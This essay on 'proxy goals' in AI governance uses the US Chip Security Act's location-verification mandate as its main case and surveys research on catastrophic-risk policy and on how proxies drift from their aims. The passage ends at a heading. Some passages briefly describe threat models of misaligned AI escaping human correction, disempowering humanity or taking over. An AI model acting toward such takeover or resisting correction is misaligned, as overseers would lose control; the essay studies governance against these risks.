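# Proxy goals in AI governance: pursuing long-term safety through present security policy

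## What is a proxy goal in AI policy?

In AI policy, a proxy goal is an objective that is valuable in its own right to the public or to security officials, and that some supporters pursue because they expect it to advance a longer-term aim, which here is reducing the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, is a good example. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced it in the House in May 2025 in response to reports of smugglers taking American AI chips into China, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). AI chips, the processors that do the arithmetic behind AI systems, are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from American designers such as Nvidia and AMD, according to a Lawfare primer. The bill would require advanced chips exported from the United States to have some mechanism for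 checking where they have gone. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. In December the annual defence bill included language from it, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026).

One way to check a chip's location is to time a signal. A server in a known place sends a message, the chip answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal can travel faster, so a reply received ten milliseconds after the message was sent means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. A server in Kuala Lumpur could use this to show that a chip is not in Beijing. The method is coarse. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts its precision at between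 10 and 1,000 kilometres.

A security official wants this because smugglers are getting around the present export controls. The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that more than 450,000 of them were smuggled there in 2024 and 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces the controls, needs leads, such as a chip that went to Malaysia on paper but sends its signal from somewhere else.

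People who fear losing control of AI want the same information for a different purpose. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the development of AI much smarter than humans. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risk from AI. Their draft would forbid training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and require any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a monitored facility. Enforcing either rule requires knowing where the chips are.

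*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) has both purposes. Most of the paper is a manual for BIS on which documents to check, how to inspect a data centre, and how to catch a fake serial number. Avellar and Grunewald also argue that the same checks could one day be used to monitor compliance with international AI agreements, and that export enforcement is a chance to test them before then.

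### Two kinds of danger

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an advanced AI system. It is a worry because nobody can install a goal in an AI model by hand or be sure which goals training has produced. An automated training process sets the model's weights, the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers that make it up, and researchers understand only fragments of what those numbers do. Scher and colleagues argue that a capable enough system with the wrong goals could permanently disempower humanity. The system might also cause human extinction, either to prevent people from building rivals or as a side effect of pursuing an unrelated goal.

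Researchers disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. That is a minority, but a startlingly large one for a technical field.

Governments mostly worry about what other people will do with AI that works as intended and stays under human control. Hostile states and criminals could use it to break into computer networks or design biological weapons, and armies could use it for intelligence work.

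Hardware matters for both dangers. Developers need thousands of chips to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. Because these chips are physical, expensive and specialised, they are much easier to count than ideas or files such as model weights, which let anyone with a copy run the model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) therefore proposes controls modelled on those for nuclear material, with a licence for each chip, tamper-evident cameras in data centres and supervised disposal of hardware that no longer works.

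### Three conditions

A policy counts as a proxy goal here if it meets three conditions:

1. It has present value: it does something that people who do not share the long-term aim want done.
2. Somebody has stated a causal path from the policy to the long-term aim.
3. That path is part of the reason why some supporters back the policy.

The condition about motive excludes luck. A trade rule might happen to slow a reckless AI project, but it was not part of a strategy if nobody supported it for that reason. Motive is also the hardest of the three conditions to establish from outside. For example, the Chip Security Act has been endorsed by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a group best known for a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In its endorsement, the Fund does not mention extinction risk. It cites 140,000 chips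 diverted to China in 2024, missile simulations and the surveillance of Uyghurs. A reader may suspect a longer-term aim but cannot establish one from that text. Avellar and Grunewald are a clearer case because they stated their longer-term aim in writing.

"Proxy goal" has no settled definition, and the literature mostly uses neighbouring terms. The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, defines an intermediate goal as one more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" and less specific than a particular intervention. The term describes a level of planning, and an intermediate goal need not appeal to anyone outside the field, as a proxy goal must. Seth Baum, a catastrophic risk researcher, uses "co-benefits" for an action's benefits other than its main intended one. Which benefit is the main one can differ between supporters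 of the same policy. For BIS, catching smugglers is the main benefit and the chance to monitor some future treaty is the co-benefit, while for Scher and his colleagues the reverse is true. A third term, "mainstreaming", means building risk reduction into work that agencies already do.

### What the strategy is not

Reframing means making a new argument for the same policy. In another text on the same bill, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks would let American companies export more chips, because officials could approve sales without fearing diversion. That argument is chosen for an audience that cares about trade. A proxy goal depends on what the measure does, so the security official benefits from it whatever arguments are made for it. Advocates can do both at once, as they have with this bill.

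Groups that share a proxy goal give nothing up, unlike the sides in a compromise. An official who wants smugglers caught loses nothing if someone else supports the same policy with treaties in mind. The bill's history, by contrast, probably includes a compromise. The 2025 version set a deadline of 180 days, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The text that the House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), allows a year and treats timed signals as only one of several acceptable methods. Rehman assumes that pressure from the chip industry explains the longer deadlines, though she has no direct evidence.

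Stepping stones are measures whose only value is as a precedent. Suppose Congress required chips to report their location to an office that never read the reports, just to make a stricter law look less novel later. Supporters of the stricter law might welcome this, but a security official would have no reason to care. Avellar and Grunewald's argument about testing is partly about setting a precedent, but their proposal is more than a stepping stone because the tests would also catch smugglers.

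None of the three conditions requires deception, which would mean telling partners something false about what the policy does or why one supports it. A supporter can have two reasons, mention only one, and still deliver what was promised, although it is fair to ask how much partners deserve to hear about the other reason.

### Two hard cases

Some policies have obvious present value but only a hoped-for connection to the long-term aim. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, suggest four areas in which researchers who worry about AI's present harms could work with researchers who worry about its distant ones. The connections they offer vary widely in quality. On norms for publishing AI research, they give each side a reason: criminals and propagandists may misuse results now, and open development of much more advanced systems may be dangerous later. That argument is clear enough to follow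 and dispute. On AI-made disinformation, they say only that a society's ability to tell what is true matters in both the near and the long term. This may well be right, but they do not say who would use that ability to do what about advanced AI. On military AI, they point to an existing coalition but do not explain how working on the issue would serve the long-term aim. They do explain the long-term importance of their fourth area, tools that let authorities steer what people see and value, but the fear there is a different one, that one generation will fix its values on all later ones.

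Under the definition above, the publishing norms qualify, but the work on disinformation and military AI does not until somebody explains how it would lead to the long-term goal. The definition requires only a stated path, which can still be a bad one, and the path from chip checks to a treaty has several weak points. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. The bill covers chips abroad, but a pact between the United States and China would have to cover the chips inside both countries. Knowing where a chip is also does not show what it is being used for. IAPS suggests that regulators could spot large clusters and roughly estimate the size of the model in training, but Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the machines.

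The Chip Security Act also illustrates the opposite problem, where a policy's present value is in doubt. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade body, called the act's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, people at Nvidia told him privately they could do it. However, they put nothing in writing, and Foster is not a neutral witness because he cosponsored the bill. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a more awkward objection, that the new feature would make the chips less secure.

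The best evidence on the other side comes from researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who evaluated location checks only as a way to enforce export controls. They simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. But one of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner that the signals have serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter.

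People with the longer aim are probably the wrong judges of a policy's present value. A working location check would help them even if it caught few smugglers, so they are always tempted to overrate it. A better test is whether people who care only about security would still want the policy after seeing the evidence. Location checks on chips seem to pass this test for now, but that could change. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer in 2025 that location verification makes sense only while Washington cares about restricting China's access to chips. If that concern went away, the measure would become only a stepping stone to the longer aim, and the security partners would have no reason to defend it.

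### Agreement without shared reasons

Stix and Maas took the name for this kind of cooperation, "incompletely theorised agreement", from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people settle on a measure but still disagree about the reasons for it. Stix and Maas think it suits cases where the underlying disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one precedent. They also compare it with the philosopher John Rawls's "overlapping consensus", in which people with incompatible moral doctrines accept the same principles of justice.

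This kind of agreement need not involve security. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) describes friends who know little of the safety literature but want AI to slow down because they worry about job losses. Scher and colleagues likewise expect that a halt could win support from people who do not worry about misaligned AI, since it would also address mass unemployment and misuse.

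Stix and Maas describe three ways such an agreement can fail. Because the partners never worked out where their agreement ends, it may break without warning when a new question comes up. Settling early on one policy can cut short a conversation that would have led everyone to a better policy. Or the partners may agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI", which commits nobody to anything and hides their disagreement. Stix and Maas's remedy for this last failure is to tie the agreement to a concrete measure, and a rule about chips would qualify.

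The danger of a sudden break is greater with security partners than with the researchers Stix and Maas had in mind. Those researchers shared a broad wish for responsible AI, yet they remain divided. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) still finds critics who regard talk of extinction as a distraction from present injustice. The sponsors of the Chip Security Act want America to stay ahead in AI. A July 2025 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), begins by stating that American technology should be the foundation of AI worldwide. Scher and his colleagues list the loss of America's lead as a drawback of their plan, and accept it. Both groups want to know where the chips are, but only Scher and his colleagues would use that information to stop large training runs in the United States.

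## Why pursue long-term safety through aims that others already hold?

The case for working with partners who have different aims predates the current excitement about AI. In *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, Baum (2015) made it for all threats that could wreck civilisation, from asteroids to nuclear war. He starts with the far future argument, which is that people should work to prevent catastrophes large enough to affect humanity for thousands or millions of years. Baum thinks this argument is sound but doubts that most of the work depends on it. Few people act for the sake of the far future, but almost all the catastrophes on his list could happen soon, and many measures against them have other benefits. People who care only about the present therefore have reasons to remove a large part of the total risk, "probably a large majority" of it.

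A strategy built on this reasoning also depends on knowing which present measures reduce the risk, a question Baum mostly leaves to later research. In AI policy, this requirement has caused the most trouble.

### How few people act for the far future

Baum cites a 1996 study by Johannesson and Johansson, who found that people discount lives saved 20 years from now at 25% a year, and lives saved in a century at 8% a year. At those rates, they value saving one person today as much as saving about 87 people in 20 years, or 2,200 people in 100 years. Tonn and colleagues found that people want humanity to plan mainly for the next 20 years or so. Baum admits that none of these researchers asked people about the far future argument itself.

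Luke Muehlhauser led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, a large American funder. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), he estimated that a few thousand people in the world would call themselves primarily longtermist, meaning that their main concern is for humanity's long-term future to go well. By comparison, the United States alone had about 700,000 registered Libertarian voters.

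Opinions may be easier to change than these figures suggest. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites a survey in which 23% of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today. But answering a survey doesn't commit anyone to act, and Baum's claim is about what people will act on.

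Anyone who expects dangerous AI within their lifetime has a selfish reason to want it made safe, so indifference to the far future may not be the main obstacle to AI safety. Shulman and Thornley point to two other obstacles. People find it hard to grasp how likely or how large an unprecedented disaster is, and although everyone benefits from preventing one, the burden falls on those who do the work.

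### Near dangers and other benefits

Baum's first way around the problem is to point out that most of the catastrophes he considers could happen in the near future. The exceptions are a few astronomical ones, such as the gradual warming of the Sun, and trouble from radio messages sent to very distant aliens. But his "far future" begins several millennia from now, so a disaster 150 years away counts as near, and he concedes that people often care little even about something that far off. For AI, the timing argument has become much stronger since he wrote. In 2015 he could say only that experts gave a significant probability to catastrophically dangerous AI in this century or the next. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) starts from a real possibility that, within ten years, AI will change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

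Baum's other way around this problem is to look for co-benefits and chances for mainstreaming. He took the first idea from climate policy and the second from disaster management, where a town that would never fund a separate hurricane programme may still include storm-surge protection in its ordinary planning. Pandemics are his easiest case, because better public health systems help against outbreaks of every size. His example from security is the Nuclear Security Summits, which Barack Obama started in order to keep nuclear weapons away from terrorists. Baum thinks they also strengthened the general norm against using such weapons.

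The argument that a catastrophe is near persuades only people who believe one could happen. Co-benefits can also persuade people who think the idea of such a catastrophe is nonsense, which is why proxy goals depend on co-benefits.

Baum sorts the risks as follows. The last column gives measures so costly that perhaps only the far future could justify them.

| Risk | When it could strike | Other benefits of reducing it | Costly measures |
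|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental change | Soon or far off | Savings, better health, happier lives | Drastic cuts in pollution |
| Emerging technologies, including AI | Soon only | Less danger from other technologies | Giving up the technology |
| Large-scale violence | Soon or far off | Savings, less small-scale violence | Disarmament that allows more small wars |
| Pandemics | Soon or far off | Better public health | Harsh quarantine |
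| Natural disasters | Soon or far off | Readiness for smaller disasters | Advanced refuges |
| Physics experiments | Soon only | Savings | None |
| Contact with aliens | Soon or far off | Science and entertainment | None |
| Unknown risks | Soon or far off | Protection against known risks | Capsules in space that return with supplies for survivors |

The row that includes AI is one of the least developed. Baum suggests that worries about other technologies could lead to general technology regulation that would also cover AI, and that an AI designed to be friendly to humanity could help with other social problems. Neither suggestion is much of a programme, and location checks on chips are a better example than anything in his paper. His "large majority" is also an impression, since he did not estimate how much each row contributes to the total risk or how much of that risk the cheap measures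 would remove.

### What should a government pay?

Shulman and Thornley quantify a similar argument. They ask whether the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution would justify more spending on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations did not matter.

Shulman and Thornley take their risk estimates from Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020). For the next century, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe (one that permanently destroys humanity's potential) at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the chance of full-scale nuclear war at 5%. If the three are independent, the combined risk is about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. On these figures, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying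 in such a catastrophe during the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They then propose a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, a network that monitors water for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy, and research on AI safety and governance. The items add up to about $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion. They assume that the package would cut the decade's risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

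- Each American's risk of death falls by 0.1 points times 5/9, the share of the world's people who would die, or about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- The Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the value of saving one life is $7 million, which makes those lives worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year means dividing by 1.07^10, or about 1.97. That leaves $646 billion.

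The package passes the cost-benefit test even though most of the assumptions count against it. Shulman and Thornley use the highest discount rate in federal guidance, count all the costs at the start, and leave out benefits to foreigners and the benefits of preventing disasters that would kill fewer than 5 billion people. About 80% of the life-years saved would belong to Americans who are already alive, and those life-years alone are worth $517 billion.

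The weak point in the argument is the assumption that the package cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If the cut is only 0.05 points, the package is worth $323 billion, less than its $400 billion cost. The break-even point is about 0.062 points. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure by imagining a vast set of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This restates the assumption without adding evidence for it. Their best guess is 0.5 points, which would make the package worth eight times its cost. It would also mean that $400 billion removes more than a quarter of the decade's risk, which seems optimistic. However, a smaller reduction could still justify the cost under other assumptions. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the package breaks even at about 0.025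 points.

The calculation is less informative about AI than about disease. Most of the money would go to pandemic measures, and Shulman and Thornley have a firmer argument for those that does not depend on forecasting unprecedented events. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. There is no past AI catastrophe on which to base a similar estimate.

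AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion, about 3% of the total. By Shulman and Thornley's cautious values, that spending pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by one in 65,000. At that price, the main worry is that the money might do harm. The AI part consists entirely of research and the design of new norms and institutions. It includes no chip rules or licences, whose costs fall mostly on companies and would not show up in a budget.

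### How much safety would this leave out?

Shulman and Thornley also make the bolder claim that funding every measure against catastrophe that passes a cost-benefit test would reduce existential risk by almost as much as basing government policy on the view that losing all future generations would be overwhelmingly bad.

One of their reasons is that the best measures against extinction are also cheap ways of saving lives now, so the first government would already have funded them. The other is that each new measure has less risk left to remove. They imagine a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then leads to an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. On its own, safer research that halves the first probability lowers the total risk by half a percentage point. If a monitoring network has already halved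 the second probability, the same research lowers it by only a quarter of a point.

Refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation are an exception. They would save few people alive today, so they fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but they might prevent extinction. Shulman and Thornley would count what citizens are willing to pay for their moral commitments. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. In Shulman and Thornley's view, longtermists may try to raise that figure by persuasion but should not press governments to exceed it, even in private. They warn that otherwise other people may fear that longtermists would use the state to impose sacrifices on them, and may shut longtermists out of politics.

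Ord, whose estimates they use, objected to their claim that a well-known longtermist argument "overshoots" by demanding extreme sacrifices. He argued that many moral views treat extinction as especially bad without adding up the happiness of future people. Someone might not want to belong to the generation that breaks a chain of 10,000 generations, for example. A government can also believe that people matter equally whenever they live without having to ruin its own citizens, just as it can believe that people matter equally wherever they are born, because there can be limits on the sacrifices that anyone may force on others. Ord added that his own advice is moderate. By his estimate, the world spends less than a thousandth of a percent of its income on these risks, and he would raise that at least 100-fold, with 1% of income as a possible later target.

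Shulman and Thornley replied that they meant only the best-known argument, which rests on the enormous expected number of future people and the value of their lives. They accept that other longtermist arguments do not overshoot, but object that these do not specify how much risk a measure must remove per billion dollars to be worth funding, which leaves governments without a threshold to apply. This is a good reply to Ord, but it makes cost-benefit analysis sound more exact than it is. The analysis gives a definite answer only once someone has estimated how much a measure would reduce risk, and for AI that estimate is a guess.

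### Measures that only the long-term aim can justify

Of the measures in Baum's table that require a large sacrifice, giving up the technology matters most for AI. If AI would not have caused a catastrophe, people would lose its help with disease and other problems for nothing. Baum thinks that sometimes only the far future could justify such a sacrifice. He hopes the measures that require less sacrifice will be enough, but says that if they are not, advocates will have to make the far future argument openly. Shulman and Thornley likewise say that slowing down dangerous technologies by paying researchers large salaries to do something else would cost the present generation too much for a democracy to keep doing it. The worldwide halt that Scher and colleagues propose would require a far greater sacrifice. Winter and Bullock, who think such a ban would be bad policy anyway, see no realistic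 chance of one in the near future.

The claim that ordinary policy gets almost all the available safety depends on whether research and testing can make advanced AI safe in time. If they can, a halt would add little. But if nobody can make such systems safe in time, the ordinary measures will mostly fail together, and the halt that voters rejected would have prevented most of the harm. Diminishing returns are a reasonable assumption when each measure removes a share of the risk regardless of whether the others work, but a much less certain one when all the ordinary measures depend on the same unsolved technical problem.

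The size of the near-term risk also affects how many measures need the far-future argument. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, reducing catastrophic risk over a decade by one percentage point is worth about $6.5 trillion to Americans. Someone who expected a slowdown to reduce the risk by several points could therefore defend a very expensive one without mentioning future generations. The difficulty is that most officials do not accept that risk estimate, and a proxy goal does little to change their minds. A security partner who supports chip checks to catch smugglers has not thereby accepted any estimate of the probability of losing control of AI. The partnership may produce tools that a halt would need, but it does not persuade the partner that a halt is necessary.

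### Do we know which present goals help?

A proxy goal does not serve long-term safety if it makes catastrophe more likely. In 2020 Muehlhauser called this problem "sign uncertainty" in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. Tighter regulation in America and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or move AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Faster progress might make politics less of a struggle over fixed resources, or leave too little time to make the technology safe.

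He illustrated the effect of possible harm with two imaginary grants of $1 million. One has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is 40 units. The other has the same chance of producing that benefit but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. It is twice as likely to help as to harm, but its expected value is 20 units. A funder can tolerate many grants that achieve nothing, but in this example a 20% chance of harm halves the expected value of the money.

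In a 2021 post, lukeprog reported that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field and had found "very little consensus" on which ones would do more good than harm. They did not even agree on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. Longtermists were so scarce that most of his grants had gone to people who, as far as he knew, were not longtermists. He would have funded more such people if he had known which goals to fund. The shortage of longtermists makes proxy goals attractive, but longtermists did not know enough to choose them well. In reply, weeatquince wrote that hardly anyone had seriously tried to gain that knowledge, and that he had seen very little scenario planning or comparison of options.

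Open Philanthropy then commissioned the survey that gave this field its definition of an intermediate goal. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities invited 229 people with knowledge of longtermist AI governance and received 107 replies. It asked how they would feel about funding each of 53 possible goals, what overall plan they favoured for surviving the arrival of advanced AI, and how likely they thought catastrophe was. The announcement did not include the results, which were in a folder that readers had to request access to. In July 2023, Rethink Priorities opened the folder to anyone with the link but kept a policy on sharing its contents. One of the team at Rethink Priorities later noted that the survey took place before ChatGPT opened new political opportunities, and may now seem to have odd omissions.

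Experts agreed widely on the narrower question of what AI companies should do. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) reports a survey in which 98% of respondents supported risk assessments before a model's release, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits, safety limits on how people use models, and red teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its faults. Most respondents supported all but one of the 50 practices listed. This is encouraging for proxy goals such as model testing, because security officials have their own reasons to want them. But it could be another incompletely theorised agreement, and it is much easier to agree that a company should run a test than to show that the test would prevent a catastrophe.

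By April 2023 Muehlhauser was willing to name policies, and did so in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023). Three concern hardware: security features on advanced chips, chip tracking combined with licences for large clusters, and a way to shut clusters down quickly. Four concern frontier models: export controls, licences to develop them, stricter information security, and independent testing. The other five are research funding for alignment (making AI do what its designers intend), research funding for information security, incident reporting, clearer legal liability, and an antitrust exemption that would let companies cooperate on safety.

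The list shows some progress, but Muehlhauser had also relaxed his standard. In 2020 he sought goals that would "clearly" improve the odds, whereas in 2023 he only "tentatively" thought that these twelve would. He warned that none had received enough scrutiny and that any of them could do more harm than good. He was also on the board of Anthropic, an AI developer, though he was unpaid and held no shares.

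He left the chip export controls already in force out of his proposals because he saw both advantages and drawbacks in them, though he thought some of his other proposals might need them. He also left out subsidies for American chip factories and AI research. A year earlier he had weakly favoured these, but he had since come to think they were probably harmful, partly because they could bring dangerous AI sooner. Such subsidies appeal to security officials, so an advocate looking for a popular proxy goal in 2022 could easily have chosen one and regretted it by 2023.

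Some of this disagreement is about what to fear most. Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues argue in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance* that the right policy objectives depend greatly on one's overall view of how to get through the transition to powerful AI. They consider three dangers: a takeover by misaligned AI, war caused by competition over AI, and the concentration of power in a small group. A measure against one can worsen another. For example, an emergency switch for every large data centre might help stop a dangerous system, but it would also give great power to whoever controlled it.

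Winter and Bullock respond to the uncertainty by choosing measures that would be useful in many different futures. They want governments to hire experts, gather information about AI development and acquire flexible legal powers, but to avoid heavy regulation until it is clearly needed. They would accept a 95% chance of wasting the money on a given measure for a 5% chance that it helps. This fits Muehlhauser's example, in which waste is tolerable but harm is serious. It also requires less foresight than picking twelve policies. But the measures are harmless only if governments use their new knowledge and powers to reduce the risk, and an agency that can see and control more of the AI industry may use them for other purposes.

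## How does a proxy goal come apart from the aim behind it?

A policy can stop serving long-term safety without anyone repealing it. Social scientists have described at least five ways this can happen, mostly in studies of bureaucracies, pollution rules and welfare programmes. It helps to distinguish them because a safeguard against one often doesn't protect against the others.

### Pushing hard on a partial measure

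A city once paid rat catchers for every rat tail they brought in. People soon noticed live rats without tails, presumably because the catchers had let them go to breed, and a few residents set up rat farms. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) call this proxy failure, which happens when people push hard on a measure that only partly tracks the aim, and the two diverge. The researchers told the University of Bonn (2023) that using a proxy always creates some pressure towards this divergence, but that the pressure need not make the proxy useless.

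Chip enforcement could fail in the same way. If Congress judged the Bureau of Industry and Security by the number of smuggled chips it recovered, the agency would score best by chasing small resellers, even if one hidden cluster mattered far more to any future treaty.

Proxy failure can also happen without anyone gaming the measure. Suppose advocates choose among many policies by how much each appeals to security officials, and that this appeal is the sum of the policy's value for long-term safety and an unrelated component. If both parts follow a bell curve and vary equally, a policy 4 points above average in appeal will, on average, be only 2 points above average in safety value. This gap tends to widen as appeal increases, so advocates who look for easy wins should expect some of those wins to do less for safety than their appeal suggests.

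### When the rule becomes the point

In *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), the sociologist Robert Merton described how officials come to treat a means as an end, which he called displacement of goals. A bureaucracy needs its staff to behave predictably, so it encourages devotion to the rules. The staff then come to see the rules as absolute and forget their purpose. They cannot adapt to cases that the drafters of the rules did not foresee, and the agency then fails because of habits that generally make it efficient.

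Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship in 1927 and needed five years of continuous residence. The naturalisation bureau ruled that his trip to Antarctica had broken that residence, although he had sailed under the American flag with an American expedition to a base on land that the United States had some claim to.

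Merton attributed such rigidity partly to officials protecting their jobs, but more to their pride in doing the work as they had learned to do it. If he was right, having honest and capable staff won't prevent it. Inspectors might go on faithfully recording a signal from every exported chip long after China's developers had switched to renting computing power in foreign data centres, where every chip is at its recorded location.

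Advocates can also trade away their aims for support. The sociologist Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) describes how this happened at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted development in a poor part of the American South. To win over local farming interests, the authority gave them a large say in its agricultural programme. They defended the agency in return, but they also turned it against some of its own policies, such as keeping the land around its reservoirs publicly owned. Selznick used the term co-optation for bringing outsiders into an organisation's decisions to head off a threat. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) credits the book with inspiring scholars to study organisations as sites of struggle between interest groups.

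Selznick did not think organisations should refuse all such bargains. In *On Sustaining Research Agendas*, a talk for the book's fiftieth anniversary that was reprinted in 2015, he warned against letting co-optation compromise too many of an organisation's goals. A safety group that depends on access to security officials faces this danger. It might stop mentioning limits on American developers because the subject spoils meetings, and after a few years it might employ nobody who still wants to raise it.

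### Who writes the details?

Capture means that a group gains control of a policy and uses it for its own benefit. The economist George Stigler pointed out that many groups try to capture any given regulator, so a useful theory has to predict which of them will succeed. He expected small groups with a lot at stake to have the advantage over large ones whose members each have little to gain. Sam Peltzman later added that no group gets everything it wants, because regulators have to balance the groups' demands.

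In 1976 Bruce Yandle, another economist, joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He found that many of them already knew it, and that companies were sometimes afraid he would get rid of costly rules. He explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that some rules have two kinds of supporter. Baptists want the law to close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they disapprove of drink. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, want the same law because it shuts down their competitors for a day.

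Bootleggers and Baptists agree on less than they seem to. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle stressed that bootleggers care about the details of a rule, not its principle. They would not support a ban on drinking on Sundays. His best example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power station to install scrubbers, expensive equipment for cleaning smoke, even if the station burned clean coal. Producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States were delighted, and so were most environmental groups. Western miners of cleaner coal lost an advantage, electricity customers paid more, and in some places the air may have been no cleaner.

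A rule can enrich bootleggers and still achieve its aim. When courts and regulators restricted logging to protect the northern spotted owl, the timber company Weyerhaeuser said it had limited its logging on 320,000 acres to comply. The restrictions also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging, which drove up the price of timber. The company's quarterly profit rose by 81%, but the owls kept their habitat. The scrubber rule was worse because the details that the dirty-coal producers wanted made it a poorer way to clean the air.

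Yandle lists some clues that bootleggers are at work, including rules that specify a technology, rules that are stricter for newcomers, and exemptions for existing firms. All of these could appear in AI policy. If a chip security law accepted only one method of checking locations, whoever owned the patent on that method would profit whether or not it caught smugglers. The version of the Chip Security Act that accepts several methods is safer in this respect. A licensing requirement for frontier developers that exempted the current leaders would protect them from competition and leave the most capable models unregulated.

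### Old rules and new uses

Even a well-drafted rule may end up doing something other than what it was written to do. *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, by the political scientists Mahoney and Thelen, begins with Britain's House of Lords, which the early Labour Party wanted to abolish as a stronghold of hereditary privilege. Governments of three parties instead limited its powers, added members appointed for life and removed most of the hereditary ones. By 2006 the House had become a notable defender of civil liberties, a role that no single reform had given it.

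Such changes often start with a question of interpretation or enforcement that the original rule left open. Mahoney and Thelen point out that some institutions begin as "ambiguous compromises" between people who agree on the means but disagree about the goals. This describes a proxy goal fairly well. The ambiguity helps the law pass, and later lets those who administer it choose how to interpret and enforce it.

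Conversion is the use of an existing rule or power for a purpose its first supporters did not intend. A government could use location checks built to catch smugglers to pressure allies in a trade dispute. Conversion can also help the long-term aim. Avellar and Grunewald hope to use export checks to monitor a treaty, which would be a conversion for any official who wanted only to catch smugglers. Advocates who rely on conversion should expect other people to try it too.

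Policy drift can happen without anyone reinterpreting a rule, because the rule stays the same while the world changes around it. Jacob Hacker argued in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004) that most American social programmes had resisted attempts to cut them but protected people less and less fully, because they had not kept up with changes in work and family life. Farrell explains in *Layering and Drift* (2005) that abolishing a programme is extremely difficult in the American system because so many people can block a bill. The same obstacles prevent supporters from updating the programme, so its opponents may be able to weaken it just by waiting.

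A rule that covers training runs above a fixed number of operations would drift in this way. As developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation, more of the dangerous ones fall below the threshold. The rule may be harder to fix later than it was to write. Galvin and Hacker studied drift in labour law, health care, welfare and disability insurance, and found that it creates new interests and alliances that then constrain reform.

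### When the partner leaves

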